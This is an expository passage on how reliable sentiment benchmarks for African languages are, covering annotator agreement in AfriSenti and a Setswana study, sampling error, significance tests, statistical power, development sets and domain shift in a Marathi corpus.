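| Language | Annotators, *AfriSenti* | Randolph's kappa, *AfriSenti* | All three labels the same, Belay and colleagues | Cohen's kappa, Belay and colleagues |
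|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hausa | 3 | 0.66 | 61% | 0.61 |
| Yorùbá | 3 | 0.65 | 63% | 0.60 |
| Moroccan Arabic | 3 | 0.62 | 52% | 0.53 |
| Igbo | 3 | 0.61 | 63% | 0.60 |
| Nigerian Pidgin | 3 | 0.60 | 51% | 0.46 |
| Twi | 3 | 0.51 | 50% | 0.47 |
| Tigrinya | 2 | 0.51 | 66% | 0.62 |
| Mozambican Portuguese | 3 | 0.50 | 46% | 0.34 |
| Xitsonga | 3 | 0.50 | 43% | 0.43 |
| Amharic | 2 | 0.47 | 64% | 0.54 |
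| Kinyarwanda | 3 | 0.43 | 38% | 0.38 |
| Algerian Arabic | 3 | 0.41 | – | – |
| Oromo | 2 | 0.20 | 40% | 0.35 |
| Swahili | – | – | – | – |

In Xitsonga, more than half of the tweets have a gold label that at least one annotator did not choose.

Oromo has by far the lowest agreement, with a kappa of 0.20. With three labels, this means that the two annotators agreed on about 47% of tweets, compared with 33% from guessing. Muhammad and colleagues had trouble finding Oromo annotators, and those they found lacked personal computers and reliable internet access. They say that they trained the annotators but still saw severe problems with label quality. Tigrinya annotators faced the same practical difficulties but reached a kappa of 0.51, so these difficulties cannot fully explain the low agreement for Oromo.

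Belay and colleagues found higher agreement for Oromo, 0.35, in data with three labels per tweet. The third label may come from the person who made the final decision. If that person could see the other two labels, the third is not independent, and the increase is weak evidence of how reliable the original labels were.

Oromo has a test set of 2,097 tweets and no training set. The best score on it, 47.1, came from a model trained on Hausa. The same model scored 68.6 on Tigrinya. The model may handle Oromo badly, too many of the Oromo gold labels may be wrong, or both. The score alone is not enough to tell which.

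### How wrong gold labels limit a test

If 20% of the gold labels are wrong, a perfect system scores only 80%. Wrong labels also make systems look more alike. Suppose there are three classes, one system labels 90% of tweets correctly and another 80%, and the systems' mistakes are unrelated to those in the gold labels. The better system scores 73%, because it and the gold label are both right on 72% of tweets and give the same wrong label on 1%. The other scores 66%, so the measured difference is seven points instead of ten.

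A simple model gives a rough idea of how kappa relates to the share of wrong labels. Assume that every tweet has one correct label, each annotator finds it 80% of the time, and mistakes are independent and split evenly between the two wrong labels. Two annotators then agree on 66% of tweets, and Randolph's kappa is 0.49, about the level of Xitsonga. A majority vote of three, with three-way splits discarded, gives the wrong label to about 6% of the remaining tweets. At Oromo's kappa of 0.20, each annotator would be right only 63% of the time, and a majority vote of three such people would be wrong on about a fifth of the tweets it kept. (The real Oromo gold labels came from the more experienced third person, whose accuracy the kappa does not measure.)

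The model does not account for mistakes that annotators share, which raise agreement. In Twi, "Tweaa" used to be an insult and is now often playful, and young people use "gyae gyimii", literally "stop fooling", to mean simply "stop". Muhammad and colleagues say that annotators often labelled Twi tweets negative because of such expressions. If all three annotators read a joke as an insult, their labels count as perfect agreement in the kappa calculation. The gold label is then wrong, and a system that learns the same mistake from the training set scores higher on the test set for repeating it.

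One way to look for such habits is to have new annotators relabel some of the data. Muhammad and colleagues had three different annotators relabel a random sample of 200 tweets and took their majority label. It matched the gold label for 75% of tweets in Hausa, 76% in Igbo, 78% in Pidgin and 85% in Yorùbá. The best Hausa model scored about 81 on weighted F1. The measures differ slightly, and with at most 200 tweets per language, the 75% could easily be off by six points or more. But if the model does match the gold labels more often than new native speakers do, a likely reason is that it learned the habits of the original annotators, who labelled both the training set and the test set, so its score would not show that it reads Hausa better than Hausa speakers.

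In *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification*, Mozetič, Grčar and Smailović (2016) studied this limit on a much larger scale, with over 1.6 million labelled tweets in 13 European languages. About 15% of the tweets were labelled twice, either by the same person or by two people. They measured agreement with a version of Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic related to kappa, that treats confusing positive with negative as worse than confusing either with neutral. They used the same measure for their classifiers, so they could compare them directly with people.

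Mozetič and colleagues proposed that agreement between annotators is roughly the highest score that software can reach. For Polish, the software's alpha stopped improving at 150,000 tweets, where it was 0.536, close to the annotators' 0.571. The limit is approximate, since the software reached 0.378 for Bulgarian, although the annotators' alpha was 0.367. Mozetič and colleagues say that agreement below 0.4 is a poor guide to how hard the task is.

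Adding badly labelled texts to a corpus can make it worse. One person labelled over 95% of the 275,588 Spanish tweets. This person labelled 40,116 of the tweets twice, and the alpha between the two sets of labels was 0.244. The software's score fell as Mozetič and colleagues added more of these tweets, and they concluded that such data is useless for training. For a language with one annotated corpus and one main annotator, having that person relabel a few hundred tweets would take little work and would show whether the labels are similarly inconsistent.

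Most corpora have too few labels per tweet to estimate precisely the limit that human disagreement sets on predictability. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) addresses the bias that comes from measuring disagreement with few annotations. If a quarter of readers would disagree with the most common reading of a tweet, three annotators would still all choose that reading 42% of the time (0.75³). Many tweets with unanimous labels are therefore less clear-cut than they seem.

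### The Setswana study

After their 65 practice tweets, the three Setswana annotators each labelled seven batches of 500, and the annotation software recorded the time of each label. Abdulmumin and colleagues used these records to find out why agreement fell during the work.

Their first result is that kappa fell from 0.92 in Batch 1 to 0.82 in Batch 4, 0.64 in Batch 5 and 0.60 in Batch 7. Kappa for all tweets was 0.76, so anyone who saw only that figure would think the whole corpus was equally reliable. Agreement also declined over 30 batches in *NaijaSenti*, although its team had expected it to improve with practice, and only the Yorùbá annotators stayed above 0.5.

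In the Setswana data, pairs of annotators split between negative and neutral 1,448 times, and between positive and neutral 420 times. Abdulmumin and colleagues think this reflects real ambiguity, since Setswana political comment is often indirect or ironic. They are inconsistent about how the confusion changed, saying in one place that negative–neutral confusion grew in later batches, and in another that it was stable while confusion grew across all labels. They rely on the second account to argue that the annotators' work had deteriorated, rather than that the tweets had become more ambiguous.

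They also checked for "autopilot", meaning long runs of the same label. The average run grew from 1.4–1.5 labels in the practice round to 1.7–1.9 in Batches 6 and 7, with a clear increase for two of the three annotators. Those two also produced more runs of five or more from Batch 5 onwards. Tiredness could explain this, but runs also get longer when one label becomes more common. If the corpus's final mix of labels were in random order, the average run would be about 1.6, and in a batch with almost no positive tweets it would be close to 2.

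Agreement varied little with annotation speed or with the features of the tweets. Annotators sped up from about 20 seconds per tweet during practice to under 9 seconds by Batch 6, but the tweets they agreed on took about as long as those they disagreed on. The biggest increase in speed came between Batches 1 and 2, when kappa was stable, and the biggest drop in kappa came after speed had levelled off. Kappa was 0.757 both for tweets that the language identification software classified as most likely Setswana and for those it classified as more likely another language. By length, kappa ranged only from 0.77 for the shortest tweets to 0.73 for the longest.

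The strongest pattern was in how far apart the three annotators labelled the same tweet.

| Time between first and last label | Tweets | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | 901 | 0.98 |
| 1 to 60 minutes | 120 | 0.80 |
| 1 hour to 1 day | 386 | 0.80 |
| Over 1 day | 2,148 | 0.65 |

Abdulmumin and colleagues conclude that annotators agree more when they label at the same time, because they are in a similar state and have had no chance to shift their standards. They note that the later batches overlapped with tests and the end of the semester, when the students spread their work over more days. They recommend that annotators finish each batch within a short window, such as 48 hours, or label the same tweets together in live online sessions.

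### Whether the labels were independent

Another explanation that fits the figures is that the 901 tweets did not get three independent labels. The paper describes the annotators as working independently and asynchronously, without seeing each other's labels. But at 9 to 20 seconds per tweet, an annotator who gets more than a few tweets ahead is already over a minute away from the others. Three people working separately would rarely stay that close for long, yet these three did so for 901 tweets. If they had just happened to work on the same afternoon, many tweets should fall between one minute and one hour, but only 120 do. It seems much more likely that they went through the tweets together. They may then have discussed the difficult ones, or two of them may have followed the third, but the timestamps cannot show whether either happened.

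A kappa of 0.98 is also remarkably high for sentiment. Mozetič and colleagues found that even careful annotators of the European data reached an alpha of only 0.7 to 0.9 when they labelled the same tweets twice. Alpha and kappa are not interchangeable, but it would be strange if three people agreed with each other more than careful individuals agree with themselves.

The time gap is also confounded with batch order, averaging less than a day in Batches 1 and 2 but more than 20 days in Batch 7. Fatigue, exams, changing standards and the end of any joint sessions would all produce the same table. The released timestamps make it possible to compare short and long gaps within a single batch, which would remove some of this confounding. A stronger test would be to have new annotators relabel some of the 901 tweets and some of those labelled days apart. If they matched the gold labels equally often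 in both groups, the 0.98 would not be evidence of better labels.

Randolph's kappa is a simple rescaling of average agreement, so the 901 tweets are easy to remove from the total. The remaining tweets have a kappa of about 0.68, or about 0.61 with three labels, which is close to what *AfriSenti* reported for Igbo and Pidgin. This is probably a fairer estimate of how often Setswana speakers agree when each decides alone. It also casts doubt on the advice about live sessions. They might well raise kappa, but if annotators talk during them, kappa no longer measures whether people reach the same reading separately. A 48-hour window avoids that problem if each annotator works alone.

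### Disagreement as error or as information

Researchers disagree about whether to treat differences between annotators as errors to remove. Mozetič and colleagues treat low agreement mainly as a warning about quality. They advise teams to monitor agreement throughout annotation, exclude annotators who contradict themselves, and send extreme disagreements to a senior annotator. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) traces this view to the long-standing assumption in machine learning that each text has one true label, and notes that other researchers see disagreement as plausible or informative.

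The case for treating disagreement as information rests on evidence that it follows patterns. In a case study, *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) found that individual annotators had stable tendencies and that certain pairs consistently agreed or diverged, which random slips would not produce. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites work on data in which people choose between chatbot answers, where over 30% of the examples contained disagreement and less than a quarter of those cases were pure error. The proportion may well differ for sentiment, since labelling tweets is a different task. The social argument is that a majority vote can consistently overrule people with a particular background. If two young annotators read a Twi phrase as a joke and an older one reads it as an insult, the gold label records only the younger reading.

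In *VariErr NLI* (2024), four annotators labelled 500 items according to whether one sentence follows from another, and wrote an explanation for each label. They then checked their own explanations and each other's. Many labels that had looked like legitimate variation turned out to be mistakes, but some disagreement remained. Items had an average of 1.50 acceptable labels after self-checking and 1.28 after peer-checking.

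An annotator may consistently disagree with the others because of a real difference of perspective or because they misunderstood a rule, such as the one about factual reports of bad events. Telling these causes apart requires asking annotators for their reasons, which takes time. Asking people to label some tweets twice is quicker and identifies those whose choices are close to random, but it does not identify consistent misunderstandings.

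In *NUTMEG*, Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) present a statistical model that uses information about annotators' backgrounds to remove unreliable labels while keeping disagreements between groups. On synthetic data with known correct answers, it recovered those answers better than traditional methods did. A corpus with three annotators from one university department gives such a model too little information to distinguish a group's view from one person's.

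Abdulmumin and colleagues take both views of the same corpus. They keep the negative–neutral disagreements as a real feature of the language, but treat the long runs and the delays as faults in the process. It is hard to decide which explanation applies to a given tweet.

### Releasing every label

A gold label does not show whether the three annotators all agreed or split two to one. Muhammad and colleagues therefore released the individual labels for *AfriSenti*, citing evidence that majority votes hide systematic disagreement linked to annotators' social and cultural backgrounds. Anyone can use these labels to recalculate agreement with a different formula, look for unreliable annotators, or choose the gold label by a different rule.

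Individual labels can also show how the work was done. *NaijaSenti* describes using three native speakers per language, but Belay and colleagues found 11 annotators in the released Pidgin labels. One of them had labelled 7,982 tweets, or 46% of the total, and another only 676. If the busiest annotator had unusual standards, nearly half of the Pidgin corpus would be affected, and nobody could check for this from the gold labels alone.

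Belay and colleagues also grouped annotators who tended to agree, and trained models to predict each group's label instead of a single majority label. Across 12 *AfriSenti* languages, their best method averaged 55.1 macro-F1, against 42.7 for training on majority labels. This is weak evidence against majority voting, because in several languages the majority-label model seems to have learned nothing. It scored 23.5 on Pidgin and 26.5 on Mozambican Portuguese, which is what a system would score by giving every tweet the most common label. In Hausa, the best grouped model scored 78.6 against 78.1 for the majority-label model, and in Igbo it scored 73.0 against 72.2. The test also used majority labels as the correct answers, so a model would lose points for correctly predicting a minority reading.

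## How corpus size limits what a score can show

Even if every gold label were right, a score would still depend on which texts were sampled for the test set. Another sample from the same pool would contain a few more easy or hard tweets, and the same model would score slightly higher or lower. This variation, called sampling error, shrinks as the test set grows, and a reader can estimate it with one line of arithmetic.

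### The margin around a score

Suppose a model would correctly label a share p of all the tweets in a pool. On a random test set of n tweets, its accuracy varies around p with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p) / n). In a bell-shaped distribution, 95% of results fall within 1.96 standard deviations of the centre. Nobody knows the true p, so the usual 95% interval uses the observed score instead:

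p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

In *AfriSenti*, the best Xitsonga score was 53.8, on 255 test tweets. Its standard error is √(0.538 × 0.462 / 255), or 0.031, which gives a 95% interval of plus or minus 6.1 points. The best Hausa score was 80.7, on 5,304 tweets, with an interval of plus or minus 1.1 points. The margin shrinks with the square root of the test set's size, so a test set four times as large only halves it. Cutting the Xitsonga margin to one point would take about 9,500 test tweets, over seven times as many as the whole Xitsonga corpus contains.

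The table covers the 12 languages with training data. For each, Muhammad and colleagues fine-tuned seven pretrained models, ran each model five times and reported the average. The margin comes from the formula above, and the lead is the difference between the best and second-best models' scores.

| Language | Training | Development | Test | Best score | Margin | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
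| Hausa | 14,173 | 2,678 | 5,304 | 80.7 | ±1.1 | 2.0 |
| Igbo | 10,193 | 1,842 | 3,683 | 79.5 | ±1.3 | 0.9 |
| Yorùbá | 8,523 | 2,091 | 4,516 | 74.1 | ±1.3 | 1.2 |
| Amharic | 5,985 | 1,498 | 2,000 | 61.8 | ±2.1 | 0.2 |
| Moroccan Arabic | 5,584 | 1,216 | 2,962 | 58.3 | ±1.8 | 0.6 |
| Nigerian Pidgin | 5,122 | 1,282 | 4,155 | 68.7 | ±1.4 | 1.1 |
| Twi | 3,482 | 389 | 950 | 65.2 | ±3.0 | 0.1 |
| Kinyarwanda | 3,303 | 828 | 1,027 | 70.6 | ±2.8 | 3.4 |
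| Mozambican Portuguese | 3,064 | 768 | 3,663 | 71.6 | ±1.5 | 0 |
| Swahili | 1,811 | 454 | 749 | 63.4 | ±3.4 | 1.9 |
| Algerian Arabic | 1,652 | 415 | 959 | 69.5 | ±2.9 | 1.2 |
| Xitsonga | 805 | 204 | 255 | 53.8 | ±6.1 | 2.2 |

These margins are probably a little too narrow, because the formula assumes that every tweet is an independent draw. Tweets from one conversation share a topic and often a tone, so a model that gets one right is more likely to get the others right. If tweets came in conversations of five, and a model's results within a conversation had a correlation of 0.1, the real margin would be about 18% wider.

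In *Sample-Size Scaling of the African Languages NLI Evaluation*, Tiwari, Ogunremu and colleagues (2026) directly measured sampling error in 16 African languages on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They scored two models on random subsets of 50 to 500 test examples. Scores varied most at 50 to 100 examples, and the variation levelled off at about 300, so they advise treating any result on fewer than 300 examples as very noisy.

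That warning is useful, but 300 examples is not a special threshold, since a model with 50% accuracy still has a margin of error of plus or minus 5.7 points at that size. Larger subsets of one fixed test set also share more of their examples, so their scores look more stable than scores on fresh text would. A random subset has the same expected accuracy at every size, which casts doubt on Tiwari and colleagues' further conclusion that small test sets exaggerate accuracy. They based it partly on Yorùbá scores that fell as the subsets grew, but their Kinyarwanda scores rose at first.

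### Accuracy or F1

The formula above is for accuracy, and *AfriSenti* is inconsistent about whether its baseline scores are accuracy or F1. Muhammad, Abdulmumin and colleagues (2023), in *SemEval-2023 Task 12*, settle the matter. Their paper reports on a competition in which 44 teams submitted systems for the *AfriSenti* data. The official measure was weighted F1, and the results include the baseline from the earlier paper, with the same 80.7 for Hausa and 47.3 for Xitsonga, among the teams' weighted F1 scores. The *AfriSenti* scores are therefore almost certainly weighted F1, and the word "accuracy" in the caption is a mistake. (The two papers also disagree about the number of Swahili training tweets, which is 1,811 in one and 1,198 in the other.)

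F1 has no equally simple formula, because one wrong label lowers the recall of one class and the precision of another. The bootstrap avoids the problem by imitating the drawing of new test sets. For a Xitsonga score it works like this:

1. Draw 255 tweets at random from the 255 test tweets, returning each one before drawing the next, so that some tweets appear several times and others not at all.
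2. Calculate the model's weighted F1 on the tweets drawn.
3. Repeat both steps a few thousand times.
4. Sort the results and remove the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. The remaining range is the 95% interval.

Bestgen (2022), in *Please, Don't Forget the Difference and the Confidence Interval*, recommends the same procedure for comparing two systems. Each round scores both systems on the same resampled texts and records the difference. In an example with English laptop reviews, one sentiment system was almost 5 points more accurate than another, and the confidence interval for the difference ran from 1.3 to 8 points. Bestgen concludes that the better system may be a substantial improvement, but that a test on new data would be welcome.

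The bootstrap is less reliable on very small samples. Arawjo (2026) compared methods using simulations in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* and warns against bootstrap intervals for fewer than 100 items. Takahashi, Yamamoto and colleagues (2021) give formulas for calculating F1 intervals without the bootstrap in *Confidence interval for micro-averaged F1 and macro-averaged F1 scores*.

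The bootstrap also needs the model's label for every test tweet, which readers of a paper rarely have. For the published Xitsonga score, the accuracy formula is a reasonable substitute, since weighted F1 is usually close to accuracy when a model uses all three labels. The margin is probably about 6 points, and it would usually be wider for macro-F1.

### Comparing two models on the same tweets

The best Xitsonga model was XLM-T, a multilingual model with extra pretraining on tweets. The worst was XLM-R-large, at 43.7. Their intervals, 47.7 to 59.9 and 37.6 to 49.8, overlap slightly. This overlap does not show that the test cannot separate them, because both models labelled the same 255 tweets, and an unusually hard sample would have lowered both scores. Comparing the models tweet by tweet removes much of this shared effect.

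McNemar's test does this by ignoring every tweet that both models got right or both got wrong. If the models are equally good, each remaining tweet is as likely to favour one as the other, like a coin toss. Where b is the number of tweets that only the first model got right and c the number that only the second got right, the test calculates

(b − c)² / (b + c)

If two models were equally good, a McNemar statistic above 3.84 would come up less than 5% of the time, and researchers conventionally call such a result significant. Suppose exactly one of the two models is right on 50 of the 255 tweets, or about 20%. A split of 31 to 19 gives 2.88, which is not significant, while 32 to 18 gives 3.92, which is. The better model therefore needs a lead of 14 tweets, or 5.5 percentage points of accuracy.

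*AfriSenti* does not report how often its models disagreed, so a reader cannot run this test on the Xitsonga scores. The table instead treats the scores as accuracy and shows how much the models could have disagreed before each gap stopped being significant.

| Model | Xitsonga score | Gap to XLM-T | Significant only if the two disagree on less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-T-base | 53.8 | – | – |
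| AfriBERTa-large | 51.6 | 2.2 | 3% of tweets |
| XLM-R-base | 47.4 | 6.4 | 27% |
| mDeBERTa-base | 47.4 | 6.4 | 27% |
| AfroXLMR-large | 47.3 | 6.5 | 28% |
| AfroXLMR-base | 45.9 | 7.9 | 41% |
| XLM-R-large | 43.7 | 10.1 | 68% |

If two models are each right about half the time and their mistakes are unrelated, one will be right and the other wrong on about 50% of tweets. Real models share some mistakes, so 20% to 40% is a reasonable guess. At that rate, XLM-T's lead over AfriBERTa-large is far too small to show which model is better. The gaps of about 6 points may or may not be due to chance, and the four models between 45.9 and 47.4 are effectively tied. XLM-T is very likely better than XLM-R-large.

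Even this last result depends on how many comparisons a reader makes. Seven models form 21 pairs, so one may well look significant by chance. The common Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. With that correction, XLM-T's lead over XLM-R-large is significant only if the two models disagree on less than about 28% of tweets.

In Hausa, AfroXLMR-large beat AfriBERTa-large by only 2.0 points (80.7 to 78.7), but the lead is statistically significant however often the two models disagree. They are wrong on 19.3% and 21.3% of the 5,304 test tweets, so they can disagree on at most 40.6% of them, and with that many tweets a 2-point lead is significant even at that maximum.

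Of the 29 SemEval teams ranked across all 12 languages, the top three on the same 255 Xitsonga tweets scored 60.67, 60.32 and 60.07. First and third are about one and a half tweets apart, and the third team came 15th overall. Luck also probably explains some of the winner's lead over the rest. If all 29 systems were equally good and each pair disagreed on 20% of tweets, the top one would still score about 4 points above the average.

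### Statistical power

A comparison that finds no significant gap may mean that the models are equally good, or that the test set was too small. The power of a test is the probability that it will detect a gap that really exists, and researchers usually aim for at least 80%. For paired comparisons, Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives a formula for the number of test items needed, which for right-or-wrong answers becomes

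n = 7.85 × (d − g²) / g²

In this formula, g is the true gap between the models and d is the share of items that exactly one of them gets right. The number 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5% and 0.84 sets the power at 80%. If two models disagree on 20% of items, detecting a 2-point gap takes 7.85 × 0.1996 / 0.0004, or about 3,900 items. With 255 items, the smallest gap the test can reliably detect is about 8 points. If the models disagree on 35% of items, which is plausible for Xitsonga, these figures rise to about 6,900 items and 10 points.

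Assuming 20% disagreement, Hausa is the only one of the 12 *AfriSenti* languages where the best model's lead (2.0 points) exceeds the smallest gap the test set could reliably detect (1.7 points). Kinyarwanda comes closest among the others, with a lead of 3.4 points and a smallest detectable gap of 3.9. Muhammad and colleagues' claim that AfroXLMR-large did best on average is better supported, because it combines results from all 12 languages.

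Low power also distorts significant results. Suppose one model is truly 2 points better than another, they disagree on 20% of tweets, and the test set has 255 tweets. The comparison will be significant only about 11% of the time. A significant result requires an observed gap of at least 5.5 points, nearly three times the true gap, and about one in 30 significant results will favour the worse model. If researchers publish only significant results, readers will see only exaggerated gaps.

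Card and colleagues (2020) argued in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* that this problem was widespread in NLP. For several well-known English test sets, they estimated the smallest gain over the best existing system that could be reliably detected, and compared it with the average gain that papers had claimed. On SST-2, a sentiment test set of 1,821 sentences from film reviews, the smallest detectable gain was 1.02 points, but the average claimed gain was 0.57. On WNLI, a reasoning test set of 147 items, the figures were 5.26 and 1.72. Most of the papers had not reported a significance test. The estimates are rough because Card and colleagues had to predict from other results how often the models agreed, but they suggest that only 46% of the comparisons had adequate power.

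They advised makers of new datasets to choose the size of the test set according to the smallest gap they want to detect. Zhu, Mak and colleagues (2020) gave similar advice in *NLPStatTest* and released a tool for the calculation. They also stressed that a significant gap may be unimportant, since any difference becomes significant with enough data. The Hausa lead is real, but whether 2 points justify running a larger model depends on the use.

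Arawjo cites a finding that only 16% of over 400 benchmark papers report any statistics. Even large tests can fail to reliably separate the leading models when their scores are close. Kotawala examined the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning with 12,032 questions, and found that four of the nine gaps between adjacent models were too small for the test to reliably detect. The number rose to six when the analysis accounted for questions on the same subject not being independent.

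Some researchers now publish the limits of their tests. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026), a study of AI agents, compared systems on 60 tasks per benchmark. A result can be significant only if the two systems differ on at least six tasks, and if they differ on exactly six, all six must favour the same system. Six coin tosses all land the same way about 3% of the time, and five do so about 6% of the time. The smallest observed gap that could be significant was therefore 10 points. The paper reports that its test would have detected a true 5-point improvement only 7.9% of the time, and that detecting one reliably would have taken 157 tasks. A sentiment corpus could include a similar statement with very little extra work.

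### Rare classes

A test set can be large enough overall and still contain too few examples of one label to measure recall on that label precisely. The Setswana test set has about 52 positive tweets, so if a model finds half of them, the margin of error on its recall is plus or minus 14 points.

For F1, *A Unified Framework for Statistical Inference and Power Analysis* calculates intervals by treating each of the model's decisions as independent. Suppose a test set of 255 tweets has 20 positive ones, and a model finds 10 of them and wrongly adds 10 others. Its F1 on the positive class is 20/40, or 0.50. If it had found one more, F1 would be 0.54. Under the independence assumption, the margin is about 18 points either way. A three-class macro-F1 would then have a margin of 6 points even if the scores on the other two classes were exact.

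About four-fifths of the variance in this example comes from the 20 positive tweets, so the team would need more positive tweets to reduce it much. Adding thousands of neutral ones would hardly help. Tiwari and colleagues recommend publishing scores for each class as well as the average, which would at least let readers see when a macro-F1 depends on a handful of texts.

### Variation between training runs

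Two training runs on the same data usually produce different models, because fine-tuning starts from random values in the new classification layer and normally processes the texts in random order. *AfriSenti* averages five runs, which reduces this variation, but does not report how far apart the runs were, so the Xitsonga score of 53.8 could be an average of five similar or very different results. Averaging also does not reduce sampling error, because every run used the same 255 test tweets.

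Training can produce score differences that sampling error cannot explain. *AfroXLMR-Social* reports six versions of one model on *AfriSenti*. On Hausa, the original version scored 79.3, a version with extra pretraining on social media text scored 62.7, and two versions with further pretraining on top of that scored 82.7 and 82.0. On Swahili, the original version scored 28.3 and the other five scored between 54.9 and 61.4. The Hausa test set has over 5,000 tweets, so the 17-point drop cannot come from the choice of tweets. A faulty training run is a plausible explanation, although an error elsewhere in the experiment is also possible. On Xitsonga, the six versions scored between 35.4 and 40.0, and 255 tweets are probably too few to tell them apart.

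Scores also vary with how researchers divide a corpus. In ten-fold cross-validation, they split the data into ten parts, train on nine, test on the tenth, and repeat until every part has served as the test set. Bestgen ran this procedure 20 times with different random divisions to test whether removing a component worsened a system that estimates the strength of joy in tweets. In three of the six comparisons, the difference was significant in only three to seven of the 20 repetitions, so a researcher who ran the procedure once could have published either conclusion. The difference in those three comparisons never exceeded 0.018 on a scale where 1 is a perfect correlation. The confidence intervals were therefore a better guide than the yes-or-no significance results.

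Cross-validation suits a small corpus because every text is used for testing. If a team used ten-fold cross-validation on all 1,264 Xitsonga tweets, the calculated margin of error would fall from about 6 points to a little under 3. The real margin would be slightly wider because the ten models would share most of their training data.

### Development sets

Development sets are small too. The Xitsonga one has 204 tweets, so a score of about 50 on it has a margin of error of nearly 7 points. If a developer uses it to choose between similar versions of a system, the choice depends largely on chance.

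Developers often use a development set for early stopping. Training usually takes many complete passes through the training set, called epochs. With too few epochs the model learns too little, and with too many it may memorise the training texts, so developers check the development score after each epoch and keep the version that scored best.

Research papers often simulate a shortage of data by shrinking the training set of a better-resourced language while leaving its development set intact, so the development set can end up larger than the training set. Kann, Cho and Bowman (2019), in *Towards Realistic Practices In Low-Resource Natural Language Processing*, point out that this is unrealistic for many low-resource languages, because somebody with only a few hundred labelled examples would do better to train on most of them.

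Kann and colleagues tested how much this matters on three tasks: producing the correct form of a word, modernising historical spelling, and converting names between scripts. They trained one model per language and saved it twice, once at the epoch with the best development score and once at the average of the best stopping epochs for other languages, which requires no development data in that language.

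| Task | Average accuracy, own development set | Average accuracy, other languages' stopping points | Largest difference for one language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word forms | 51.3 | 50.0 | 18.0 |
| Historical spelling | 74.9 | 74.2 | 2.4 |
| Names between scripts | 21.8 | 22.3 | 1.3 |

Average accuracy is nearly the same with and without a development set, but accuracy for a single language can differ widely. On Azeri word forms, the model reached 64% at epoch 217, chosen with a development set, and 46% at epoch 324, chosen without one. Across the task's 103 languages, accuracy was higher with the language's own development set for 72, lower for 23 and the same for 8. A published score for a single language could therefore be well above what a user without a development set would get.

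None of these tasks is sentiment classification, and the models were trained from scratch, so the effect may differ in size when fine-tuning a pretrained model. Kann and colleagues add that the usual practice may be good enough for comparing methods under equal conditions when the absolute score doesn't matter. The *AfriSenti* baselines are probably less affected by the problem, since Muhammad and colleagues trained all of them for ten epochs.

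For Xitsonga, the 204 development tweets are 16% of the corpus. Moving them to the test set would cut the margin of error on the best score from 6.1 points to about 4.6. Adding them to the training set would enlarge that set by 25% and might improve the system, as extra training reviews have done for Yorùbá, but the score would be just as uncertain. With a chatbot-style model that needs only instructions and a few examples, most of the 805 training tweets could also be used for testing.

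## What data from one platform says about other text

A larger test set gives a more precise score, but only for the kind of text it contains. Measuring how well a system trained on tweets classifies the sentiment of letters to a clinic requires labelled letters. Few low-resource languages have labelled text from more than one source. Marathi, a language of western India, and four Nigerian languages do, and their scores fall substantially when a system is trained on one source and tested on another.

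### Three ways sources differ

Researchers describe a source as a probability distribution P(x, y) over texts x and their labels y. This distribution can change in three ways, which often occur together.

The distribution of texts, P(x), may differ between sources. In the Marathi corpus *L3Cube-MahaSent-MD* (Pingle, Vyawahare and colleagues, 2023), political tweets average 26.9 words and television subtitles 6.4. Training on long tweets about parties and ministers gives a model few examples of lines like "You look great".

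The share of each label, P(y), may also differ between platforms. Suppose a system catches 80% of negative texts and wrongly flags 10% of the others. If 40% of tweets are negative, it flags 38 in every 100, and 32 of those flags are correct, a precision of 84%. If only 10% of messages to a clinic are negative, the same system flags 17 in every 100, and 8 of those flags are correct, a precision of 47%. A ministry that counted flags would conclude that 17% of the clinic's messages were negative. If it knew the system's two rates, it could calculate the true share as (0.17 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 10%. This correction works only if both rates are the same for tweets and clinic messages.

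Finally, the same words may express a different sentiment on another platform, which changes P(y | x). "I cried from start to finish" is usually praise in a film review and a complaint in a message about a maternity ward. Different labelling rules can also change P(y | x). Pingle and colleagues' annotators marked a film-review sentence as negative if it reported something bad happening in the story, while the Setswana annotators marked factual reports of bad events as neutral. In the Marathi corpus, "Yes" on its own in a subtitle is labelled positive, and a tweet offering condolences is labelled negative.

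A user can easily check for differences in length and vocabulary using unlabelled text, but checking label shares or meanings takes a labelled sample from the new source.

### How far a tweet score reaches

When researchers randomly split one pool of tweets into training and test sets, the test score supports some claims much better than others. This table lists the claims from narrowest to broadest.

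| Claim: the system would score about the same on... | What else has to be true |
|---|---|
| more tweets from the same search and the same months | Nothing, apart from sampling error |
| tweets from a later year, found by the same search | Topics, slang and users have changed little |
| all tweets in the language | The tweets that the search missed resemble those it found |
| other online writing, such as film reviews | Differences in writers, length, topics and label shares do not matter |
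| anything written or said in the language | The score holds for letters, speech, and every region and age group |

The *AfriSenti* scores support the claim in the top row. *AfriSenti* reports no test on later tweets, or on tweets that its searches by place and stopword could not find. Readers can easily take the statement that a model "scores 80.7 on Hausa sentiment" as the claim in the bottom row.

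### Four kinds of Marathi text

The Marathi corpus has about 60,000 labelled sentences from four domains.

| Domain | Origin | Training texts | Test texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political tweets | Tweets by politicians and activists | 12,114 | 2,250 |
| General tweets | Search for Marathi stopwords, 15 words at most | 12,000 | 1,500 |
| Subtitles | English lines from the sitcom *Friends*, machine-translated | 12,000 | 1,500 |
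| Film reviews | Sentences from reviews on seven Marathi websites | 12,000 | 1,500 |

Pingle and colleagues gave every domain equal numbers of positive, negative and neutral texts, so differences in label shares cannot explain any fall in score from one domain to another. In a real change of source, the shares would usually change too, which could lower a model's score more. To find enough positive and negative sentences in the three new domains, the team first ran existing sentiment software on the sentences and had annotators start with those it tagged as positive or negative. The software's tags matched the final labels only 60–70% of the time. This selection probably favours sentences with obvious sentiment words.

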